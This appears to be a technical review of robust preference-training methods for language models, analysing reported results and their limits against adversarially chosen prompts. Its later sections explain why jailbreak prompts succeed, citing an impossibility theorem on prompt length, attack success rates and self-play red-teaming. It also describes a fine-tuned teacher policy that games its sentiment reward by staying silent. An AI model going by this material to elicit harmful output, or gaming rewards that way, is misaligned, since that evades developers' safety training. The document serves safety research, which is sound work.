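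### Reward models under a growing radius

Mandal and colleagues varied the radius of a total variation ball from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes the loss in average performance easier to see. They trained Gemma-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, on 400,000 items from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They evaluated reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. They evaluated robust DPO on held-out Unified-Feedback data and on two out-of-distribution benchmarks, HHH Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT Bench (conversations). All figures are accuracies in percent.

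| Radius ρ | Reward model: RewardBench | DPO: Unified-Feedback | DPO: HHH | DPO: MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

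For the reward models, Mandal and colleagues call a radius of ρ = 0.2 optimal, but its gain of 0.6 points is about as large as the standard error over five runs and could easily be chance. Within RewardBench, Reasoning rose from 66.8 to 71.4, while Chat-Hard, which contains difficult chat comparisons, fell from 45.0 to 42.5. The Chat-Hard loss is the clearest of these changes, at more than three standard errors. Mandal and colleagues also chose the radius using the benchmark itself, which inflates the result. In a single series of runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, standard training scored 79.3 and no radius scored higher.

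At radii above 0.2, the averages collapse, but some individual runs do not. A table of single runs lists 73.4 at ρ = 1.0, where the five-run average is 46.4. If that run was one of the five, the other four averaged about 40%, which is worse than guessing. A large radius seems to make training unreliable, and a developer who trained only once might not notice the problem.

Smaller effective samples are an obvious possible cause of the loss in average performance. In a batch of 16 records, the weights leave an effective size of 8.7 at ρ = 0.2, 4.1 at ρ = 0.4 and 1 at ρ = 1.0. But a test by Mandal and colleagues, who removed one dialogue dataset from the training data, suggests that this is not the whole cause. With a chi-squared radius of 0.4, which keeps the effective size at 56% of the batch or more, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.5, compared with 73.0 for standard training. On the same data,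 accuracy was 72.3 with a total variation radius of 0.8, which can leave a batch of 16 with an effective size of 1.3. These were single runs, so the chi-squared result may be another failed run.

Mandal and colleagues trained policies with robust PPO on 5,000 items and counted a pair as correct if the policy gave the better response a higher probability. At ρ = 0.1, the RewardBench average rose from 48.7 to 52.3 and the reasoning score from 45.9 to 55.9. The entire reasoning gain came from one set of maths problems, where accuracy rose from 14.1 to 38.3, while average accuracy on the six sets of coding problems fell from 77.6 to 73.5.

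A score of 14.1 is far below the 50 that guessing would give, so the standard policy must systematically favour some feature of the wrong answers. Weakening that bias would raise the score without any improvement in mathematical ability. Similarly, in the PPO results for Mistral, robust training raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 36.8 to 48.4, but both are below chance, so the comparison is better evidence of a failed baseline than of a benefit from robust training.

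### Why robust DPO gained on its own training distribution

With DPO, by contrast, accuracy on Unified-Feedback rises with each increase in the radius ρ, from 60.9 to 64.5, although standard DPO should do best on this distribution. HHH accuracy stays close to its starting value up to ρ = 0.6, rises to 70.6 at 0.8 and then drops to 64.5. On MT Bench, the best radius in the table is 0.4, but the paper's text gives 0.5, which is not in the table. The text also describes a consistent improvement on all the datasets as the radius grows, which the HHH results do not support.

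At ρ = 1.0, the policy is better than standard DPO in distribution and worse on HHH, which is the opposite of what one would expect if robust training worked as intended. The HHH result is uncertain, with a reported error of 2.6 points, but Mistral shows a similar drop, from 75.5 to 70.8.

One likely explanation is that standard DPO had not trained for long enough. On the same data, the standard reward model reached 76.5 accuracy on Unified-Feedback after two epochs, while DPO reached 60.9 after one. The scores may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that DPO had plenty of room to improve. The reward model was probably closer to its limit, and a radius of 1.0 lowered its in-distribution accuracy to 75.4 in a single run.

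Measuring success by accuracy may also favour robust DPO. The average DPO loss keeps rewarding larger margins on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, but accuracy depends only on whether the ranking is right. An adversary that picks the hardest records directs training toward wrongly ranked pairs, where correcting the ranking raises accuracy. With a radius of 1.0 and batches of eight, it would put all the weight on one record per batch.

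Neither explanation involves a shift in the prompts. Separating these explanations from robustness would require comparing robust DPO with ordinary DPO that uses a higher learning rate, more epochs or a simple rule for selecting hard pairs. Mandal and colleagues used only one learning rate and one β for DPO, but Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO is sensitive to both.

Robust DPO helped on some benchmarks. On Mistral, a radius of 0.4 raised accuracy from 69.5 to 71.5 on Unified-Feedback, from 75.5 to 80.6 on HHH and from 67.7 to 72.1 on MT Bench. These gains would be useful whatever caused them, but they come from one run at each radius.

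### Average and worst-group accuracy on emotional text

Jian and Yang measured both average and worst-group performance under controlled shifts. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, to continue texts from a dataset about emotions, using the first four tokens of each text as the prompt. The model wrote eight continuations, and a classifier's scores for fear and anger, weighted 80 to 20, determined the preferred and rejected responses. The groups were six clusters that made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. The table gives average results over three seeds on the original mix.

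| Method | Qwen: average | Qwen: worst group | Llama: average | Llama: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 88.75 | 86.19 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 84.16 | 81.00 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 87.53 | 84.17 |
| TPO, group level only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 89.03 | 87.02 |
| Full TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 90.57 | 87.55 |

On Qwen, the group-only variant lost 2 points on average and did not improve the worst group. When all six groups had equal shares of the test data, its average was 1.2 points above DPO's, but its worst-group gain of 0.6 was smaller than the variation between seeds. Jian and Yang describe this variant as equivalent to GR-DPO, but they limited its radius to 0.2 or less, so the adversary could raise the smallest group's share to at most 23%. The result is therefore weak evidence against a full worst-group objective.

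Full TPO raised Qwen's worst-group accuracy by 7.3 points without measurably lowering its average accuracy. Most of this gain seems to come from perturbing the prompt embeddings. With only that component active, worst-group accuracy was 83.77 and average accuracy was 85.93. The perturbation does not weight groups by their loss. It probably acts as a regulariser that keeps the model from fitting details of the training prompts, much as strong penalties helped models generalise on rare groups in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

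WDPO's results depend on the model. It was compared with DPO on ten measures, which were average and worst-group accuracy on the original mix and under each of four shifts. On Qwen, WDPO beat DPO on nine of the ten but lowered the in-distribution average by 2 points. On Llama, it fell below DPO on nine and led only on worst-group accuracy after synonym substitution, by 0.4 points. Dr.DPO raised Qwen's worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points, which is surprising for a method that gives hard pairs less weight, but it lowered Llama's average and worst-group accuracy by about 5 points each. A developer could not have predicted from one model's results whether either method would help the other model.

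TPO also did better than DPO on larger models. Averaged over the four shifts, it beat DPO by 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 5.2 on Llama-3.2-3B. But DPO's in-distribution accuracy was lower on these models than on their smaller counterparts (78.6 against 86.9 for Qwen, and 85.2 against 88.8 for Llama). Each model was judged on its own continuations, so the tests differ, but the lower accuracy could mean that the DPO settings suited the larger models poorly. Jian and Yang note that, within each model family, TPO gained more where DPO's accuracy was lower.

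The tuning method also favours settings that lose little average accuracy. Jian and Yang chose TPO's settings by average accuracy on validation data from the original mix, without using the shifted test data. This is a fair test of robustness to unknown shifts, but it rules out any radius that noticeably lowers average accuracy. TPO's search grid had 640 combinations, and a larger search is more likely to find a setting that scores well by luck. For the other methods, Jian and Yang searched comparable ranges where the original papers gave them and otherwise used the published defaults.

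The shifts were mild. The prompt shift replaced at most one word, chosen from a list of six. The preference shift reversed the weights on fear and anger, yet DPO's accuracy on Qwen fell only from 86.9 to 82.9, so most pairs must have had similar rankings under both criteria. Larger shifts might justify a larger radius, which could reduce average performance more.

### From preference pairs to generated answers

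A policy can rank two given responses correctly and still write poor ones. Mandal et al. and Ramesh et al. tested their language models on such rankings. Jian and Yang also tested theirs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, six benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, some of which require the model to write an answer. They trained the models for one epoch on UltraFeedback, using its categories as groups.

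On Llama-3.2-1B, the average scores were 28.3 for DPO, 28.0 for WDPO, 29.0 for Dr.DPO and 28.8 for TPO. The differences are small and come without error bars. WDPO's largest loss was on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, where it scored 47.9 against DPO's 51.3. TPO's clearest gain was also on IFEval, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 79.6 with TPO at the best of three label radii and 75.4 with DPO. About half of that gain remained with a label radius of zero.

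TPO shows no sign of harming general ability at small radii in these scores, and it added only about 15 minutes of training on two GPUs for the 1-billion-parameter model. But the leaderboard does not score prompt groups separately, so we cannot tell from it whether TPO improved the answers for a rare group.

Independent tests of the robust methods also seem scarce. Kim and colleagues reran Dr.DPO, and Jian and Yang reran both Dr.DPO and WDPO, but each team was proposing a competing method. A more direct measurement of the trade-off would compare a robust policy with an equally well-tuned DPO policy by having people judge both policies' responses to each group of prompts.

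## Protection against prompts chosen by an adversary

The experiments on shifted prompts fixed their test prompts without looking at the trained policy. A hostile user can try prompts on the finished model and needs only one that works. Let f(x) be the probability that the policy gives a harmful response to prompt x. For a population that sends prompts with probabilities q(x), and for an opponent who picks the prompt, the rates of harmful responses are

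$$\sum_x q(x)f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_x f(x).$$

Suppose the policy always fails on a family of prompts that makes up one in a million ordinary requests. If a new population sends these prompts a thousand times as often, the failure rate rises to one in a thousand, and a total variation ball of radius 0.001 covers that shift. An adversary who knows these prompts can send only them and get a harmful response every time. Covering this adversary requires a total variation ball of radius 0.999999 or a KL ball of radius 13.8 nats. With a ball that large, the objective is close to the loss on the single worst training record.

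The opponent can also repeat a prompt. If each response is harmful with probability 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one harmful response.

Each kind of method depends on a different condition to protect against an adversary's prompt. Reweighting requires the training data to contain that prompt or one like it. Perturbing prompts requires a distance measure under which the adversary's prompt is close to a training prompt. Limiting divergence from a reference policy requires that policy to behave well on the prompt.

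### Prompts that the training data lack

If the 400,000 items on which Mandal and colleagues trained their reward models were independent draws, the probability that a family with a share of one in a million is missing from them is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{400{,}000}\approx e^{-0.4}\approx 0.67.$$

Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no prompts from the adversary's family, because there is no example to give more weight. A single example has little influence. With batches of 16 and two passes over the data, it appears in two of 50,000 batches. A radius of 0.2 can raise its weight from 0.06 to 0.26, but only in those two batches.

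About three million draws would give a 95% chance of including this family. But the opponent can choose among many families. If 10,000 of them each have a share of one in a million, about 6,700 are missing from 400,000 draws and about 180 from four million. Testing on random prompts has the same limit. After 400,000 test prompts without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 7.5 in a million ordinary requests fail, but thousands of prompts could still fail every time.

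The convergence theorem for Mandal and colleagues' policy stage rules this problem out by assuming that every prompt has a probability of at least ν. This limits the number of prompts to at most 1/ν. If ν is one in a million, there can be at most a million prompts, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allows 100 million two-word prompts.

The policy may still handle a family of prompts missing from the training data, because a refusal learned on one harmful request usually carries over to similar ones. Protection against that family then depends on this generalisation, not on the robust objective.

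### Prompts that are close to the training data

Perturbation methods can reach prompts outside the data if the distance is chosen well. TPO adapts its perturbations of the prompt embeddings to the current policy during training, whereas Jian and Yang tested prompt shift with synonym substitutions that did not depend on the policy.

Testing one random rewording of each request can greatly understate how often an adversary succeeds. Suppose each of ten rewordings has an independent 5% chance of causing a failure. The test would find a failure rate of 5%, but an adversary who tries all ten would succeed on about 40% of requests. Real rewordings are not independent, so the gap would be smaller. An adaptive test would still have to search for the worst rewording of each prompt separately for each policy.

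Jian and Yang also tested TPO and other methods against an adversary who corrupts preference labels before training. TPO did better than the other methods when the corruption was targeted and extensive. The test data was left clean, so the experiment does not measure protection against prompts chosen after training.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split a prompt into a concept, which is the information the user wants, and a query, which is the wording around it. Their adversary may change the query but not the concept. This suggests that a suitable distance would treat two prompts with the same concept as close even if they share few words. The vectors behind TPO and WDPO don't guarantee this. Su and colleagues avoid measuring distances between prompts by assuming that the adversary can move the model's output distribution by at most ε. This assumption is convenient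 for a proof, but a developer can't know ε without already knowing the most damaging prompt.

### What the reference policy does on the same prompt

If the developer enforces a ratio cap C whenever the model generates a response, then on every prompt

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)\;\le\;C\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\text{harm}\mid x).$$

However, the adversary also chooses the right-hand side of the bound. The table shows the highest probability of harm that a cap of e and a KL limit of 1 nat allow as the reference policy's probability of harm rises.

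| Reference policy's probability of harm | Ratio cap of e | KL limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 22% |
| 5% | 14% | 56% |
| 37% or more | 100% | 100% |

Once the reference policy gives harmful responses 37% of the time, neither limit excludes anything. At higher rates, a cap can even force the trained policy to keep giving harmful responses. If the reference policy is harmful 99% of the time on some prompt, its other responses have a total probability of 1%, and a cap of e lets the trained policy raise that to at most 2.7%. The trained policy must then give harmful responses at least 97.3% of the time, however much higher the reward model scores a refusal.

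Reference policies do have such prompts. Su and colleagues tested a public model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The model complied with 32% of the requests when asked directly, and its average compliance rate across these direct requests and ten kinds of adversarial prompt was 44%. A policy that stays close to this model on every prompt inherits much of that behaviour.

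### Reference models in unfamiliar situations

A model that imitates only trustworthy people can still be a weak anchor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, start from the difference between the people and the model imitating them. Suppose the people never take some action, but the model, trained on too little data to rule it out, gives it a probability of 5%. The divergence of the people from the model is only 0.05 nats, so the imitation looks good by the usual measure. A fine-tuned policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

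Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Take any hypothesis, and an event E that has never happened. Another hypothesis makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward. No data collected so far can distinguish the two. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator gives the switching behaviour a share of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that makes the switch therefore satisfies

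$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\;\le\;\Delta\log 2.$$

Cohen and colleagues divide by log 2 where the argument gives a multiplication, which only loosens their bound.

The amount of training data does not appear in this bound. More data leave fewer simple events that have never happened, so describing E takes more bits. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

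Whether the theorem is a problem for KL limits used in practice depends on Δ and on the period over which divergence is measured. The theorem's bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. A program of 100 bytes, or 800 bits, gives a bound of 555 nats. That is far above the KL targets of 3 to 12 nats in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, but those targets apply to single responses, and 555 nats spread over a million responses is less than 0.001 nats each.

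Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that waits for an unprecedented event. A hostile user can create one immediately by writing an unusual prompt, so their argument partly applies here. It shows that a KL limit permits bad behaviour on such a prompt, but not that fine-tuning produces it, since training never rewarded that behaviour on that prompt.

Their experiment shows that a bad policy may need little divergence from the base model. They fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. The policy's architecture held the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation to a budget of 10 or 20 nats. The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teachers used most of the budget on the first few silences, after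 which further silence was likely under the base model. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better 84.7% of the time at a budget of 10 nats and 88.7% at 20.

A policy that is nearly always silent can stay within 10 nats of the base model only if that model gives silence a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the policy is further from human behaviour than from the model. The experiment had only seven runs, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little. Nobody chose its opening text to cause trouble, so it is evidence about weak anchors and not about hostile prompts. Cohen and colleagues also concede that it does not test the theorem's claim that the highest-reward policies are simple.

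Total variation is a worse limit on the policy than KL. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets the policy take an action 1% of the time even if the reference policy never takes it, which no finite KL limit allows.

### An impossibility theorem for prompted models

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that no tuning of a fixed model is safe against prompts if it leaves an undesired component in place. They score every sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) for some behaviour and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight w, and a well-behaved component P₊. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the weight of the ill-behaved component to

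$$w(s)=\frac{w\,P_-(s)}{w\,P_-(s)+(1-w)\,P_+(s)}.$$

The theorem has three conditions:

1. The initial weight w is greater than zero.
2. After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋'s next sentence is at most some negative number γ.
3. In text that P₋ generates, each further sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than b nats on average, however long the text already is.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

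$$\frac1b\left(\log\frac1w+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right).$$

Wolf and colleagues estimate that, for LLaMA models, log(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and b is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between 1.1 and 6.7 sentences. In their tests on Llama 2 13B chat, the model's behaviour deteriorated at roughly the predicted length.

The theorem does not depend on the training objective, so it applies to policies trained with GR-DPO or TPO as well as DPO, as long as its conditions hold. A robust objective that made w a thousand times smaller would lengthen the required prompt by 6.9/b sentences, or 1.4 at b = 5. Fine-tuning might even shorten the prompt by raising b, which Wolf and colleagues estimated to be five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. If tuning lowered w from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ but raised b from 1 to 5, the required length would fall from 10.6 sentences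 to 4.9. They conjecture that preference training has this effect in general, but do not prove it.

Common additions to a model increase the length of the prompt an adversary needs, but a long enough prompt still succeeds. With a fixed safety instruction in front of every conversation, the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a dialogue, the adversary has to write more to offset the model's own well-behaved replies. Choosing the best of n responses adds (log n)/b sentences to the required length, which is about half a sentence for n = 16 and b = 5. All of these results except the one on best-of-n sampling need further conditions.

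The main objection is that the second and third conditions may not hold. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the worse part need not stay bad after every prompt or stay distinguishable from the better part as the text grows. For example, a model might produce a bad sentence with probability one in a million at every step, whatever came before. The bad behaviour then has a positive probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model, because a persistently bad component would produce long runs of bad sentences, and the model makes such runs so improbable that the component's weight must be zero. The theorem's relevance to a tuned model therefore depends on whether tuning leaves behind a coherent bad character or only scattered errors. The many successful attacks on deployed models suggest that something like a coherent character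 often remains.

The estimates of w and b are also uncertain. Nobody can extract the true components from a language model, so Wolf and colleagues measured separately tuned models instead. Their score applies to one sentence at a time, and a rude sentence is much easier to obtain than a long, correct set of dangerous instructions. The theorem concerns a model with fixed weights whose only input is the prompt. It does not rule out protection by a separate system that checks requests and responses, and Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it runs.

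Su and colleagues prove a second result of this kind. They call a model broken if its total probability of answering a harmful request with harmful text is above a threshold. They then give a lower bound on the chance that an adversary can break a model drawn at random from those that training might produce. The bound is close to 1 when there are many possible harmful texts and training has not concentrated the model's outputs too strongly in the safe region.

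The theorem depends mostly on the second requirement. Suppose there are about 1,000 possible texts, half of them harmful, and the threshold is 10%. If training confines the outputs to a safe region a tenth as wide as the full space in each of the roughly 1,000 directions, the concentration factor is about 10^1000. For an adversary with little power, the term that should offset it is only about 10^(−386), so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that alignment leaves the harmful texts among the possible outputs and that the adversary can move the outputs toward them.

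### A different reference policy for harmful prompts

If the reference policy is a bad anchor on harmful prompts, a developer can replace it there. Su and colleagues do this in E-RLHF. For each training prompt x that a classifier labels harmful, they build a safer version x_s, in the experiments by adding a sentence that asks for an ethical response. The policy still sees x, but the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy's responses to x_s. The best policy on such a prompt becomes

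$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x_s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In the DPO version, E-DPO, the same substitution changes the margin. Suppose the reference policy finds a refusal and a harmful answer equally likely on x, but the added sentence makes the refusal ten times as likely as the harmful answer. With β = 0.1, the policy starts training with a margin of −0.23 instead of zero and a loss of 0.81 instead of 0.69. To reach any given margin, its ratio of refusal probability to harmful-answer probability must be ten times as high as under DPO.

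Su and colleagues justify the change by noting that the ordinary KL penalty never removes a harmful response that the reference policy might give. This is true but less serious than it sounds, as they partly concede in a footnote. If the refusal's reward is higher by 2 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(−20), or about two billionths. The harmful answer remains likely only where the reward model fails to penalise it or where training never took effect. A better anchor helps in the first case but not in the second, because there the policy has learned neither the reward nor the anchor.

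The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. The averages cover direct requests and ten kinds of adversarial prompt, and the other columns show the most successful kind for each model.

| Model | HarmBench: average | HarmBench: highest | AdvBench: average | AdvBench: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.5 | 65.0 | 40.1 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 42.0 | 54.0 | 28.4 | 61.0 |
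| E-DPO | 37.0 | 51.0 | 20.9 | 53.0 |

An opponent would use whichever kind of attack works best, and against such an opponent E-DPO's gain on HarmBench is 3 points, compared with 5 on average. The 8-point gain on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, was measured on only 100 prompts, so sampling error could account for much of it. E-DPO scored slightly lower than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability (6.6 versus 6.8). When Su and colleagues added the safety sentence to all training prompts instead of only the harmful ones, safety got worse, so the benefit depends on separating harmful prompts from the others.

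E-RLHF thus treats harmful requests as a group. The worst-group methods can use the same label, which is sensible because it groups prompts by what the developer fears instead of by topic or language. However, any group's average can hide a subgroup with a much higher failure rate. If 1% of harmful requests always succeed and the rest never do, the group's failure rate is 1%, but an adversary who knows one of those requests succeeds on the first attempt.

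### Training on prompts that an attacker model writes

Developers can also widen the ambiguity set by generating new prompts during training. An attacker model writes prompts meant to cause failures, a defender model responds, and a judge scores the responses, so nobody has to label data in advance. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a single model for both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, gives the attacker seed requests to rewrite, some harmful and others harmless but similar. For example, a harmless seed might ask for a program that reads public government files, and a harmful one for a program that deletes them. The defender loses points for harmful responses and for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything.

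This objective resembles the KL methods from earlier, with a text generator in place of the training data. The attacker pays a KL penalty for straying from the reference model. If G(x) is the probability that the reference model would write prompt x in the attacker's role, and L(x) is the defender's loss on it, then without the extra reward terms the best attacker writes x with probability

$$Q(x)\;\propto\;G(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{L(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

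KLDPO's adversary has the same form but can only reweight existing records. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so Q excludes almost no prompts, though it favours those the model is likely to generate. A prompt with probability e^(−100) under G becomes common only if its loss exceeds that of ordinary attacks by about 100β, and it must first appear during training.

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of this game, the defender's response to any prompt has a reward of at least zero, which they equate with safety. The proof assumes that a refusal always has a reward of zero. The defender can then guarantee a reward of zero by refusing everything, so the value of the game cannot be negative. If some prompt gave the defender a negative reward, the attacker would switch to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

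This is the closest any of these methods comes to a guarantee against chosen prompts, but it has several gaps. For a policy that samples its responses, the argument bounds only the average reward on a prompt, so on a prompt that the trained attacker never sends, the defender could give an excellent answer half the time and a harmful one otherwise and still average zero. Safety is also measured by the judge, which an opponent can try to fool. The training reward that Liu and colleagues use penalizes harm and wrongful refusal separately. If the penalties are equal and the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, a harmful answer scores the same as a refusal. The guarantee also holds only at equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is difficult to reach in practice.

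The aggregate results are nevertheless encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks. Among models that had already been through preference training, the largest reduction in the attack success rate was 95%. The attacker's prompts were also 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which tended to cover only a few themes.

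*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) objects to using one model as both attacker and defender, because shared parameters can mix up the two objectives and may teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Its alternative, AdvGame, jointly trains two separate models with objectives that are not exact opposites. This may produce stronger attackers, but the argument behind the equilibrium theorem no longer applies. If the attacker is rewarded for something other than the defender's loss, switching to a prompt on which the defender fails may not increase its reward.

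Human opponents keep searching for new attacks after training ends and the attacker model has stopped. Su and colleagues describe the field as a cat-and-mouse game in which new ways around the defences keep appearing.

### A reference policy that asks for help

A developer who wants a bound for every prompt without solving such a game needs a reference policy that is trustworthy on every prompt. Cohen and colleagues propose such a policy, a pessimistic imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose two plausible models give action A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and action B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The imitator then takes action A with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

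If the correct model of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. A system that stays within k nats of the imitator is then also within k nats of the people, and it gives zero probability to any action they would never take. Cohen and colleagues measure divergence under the worst sequence of observations, so the guarantee covers prompts chosen by an adversary. An unusual prompt would make the plausible models disagree, and the system would ask for help where an ordinary imitator would guess. Earlier work by Cohen and colleagues shows that the cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over infinite time, so the probability can exceed 10% only a finite number of times.

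Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where failures could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. The guarantee is also relative to the people being imitated, so if a prompt can deceive them into giving a harmful answer, a policy that stays close to them may give it too.
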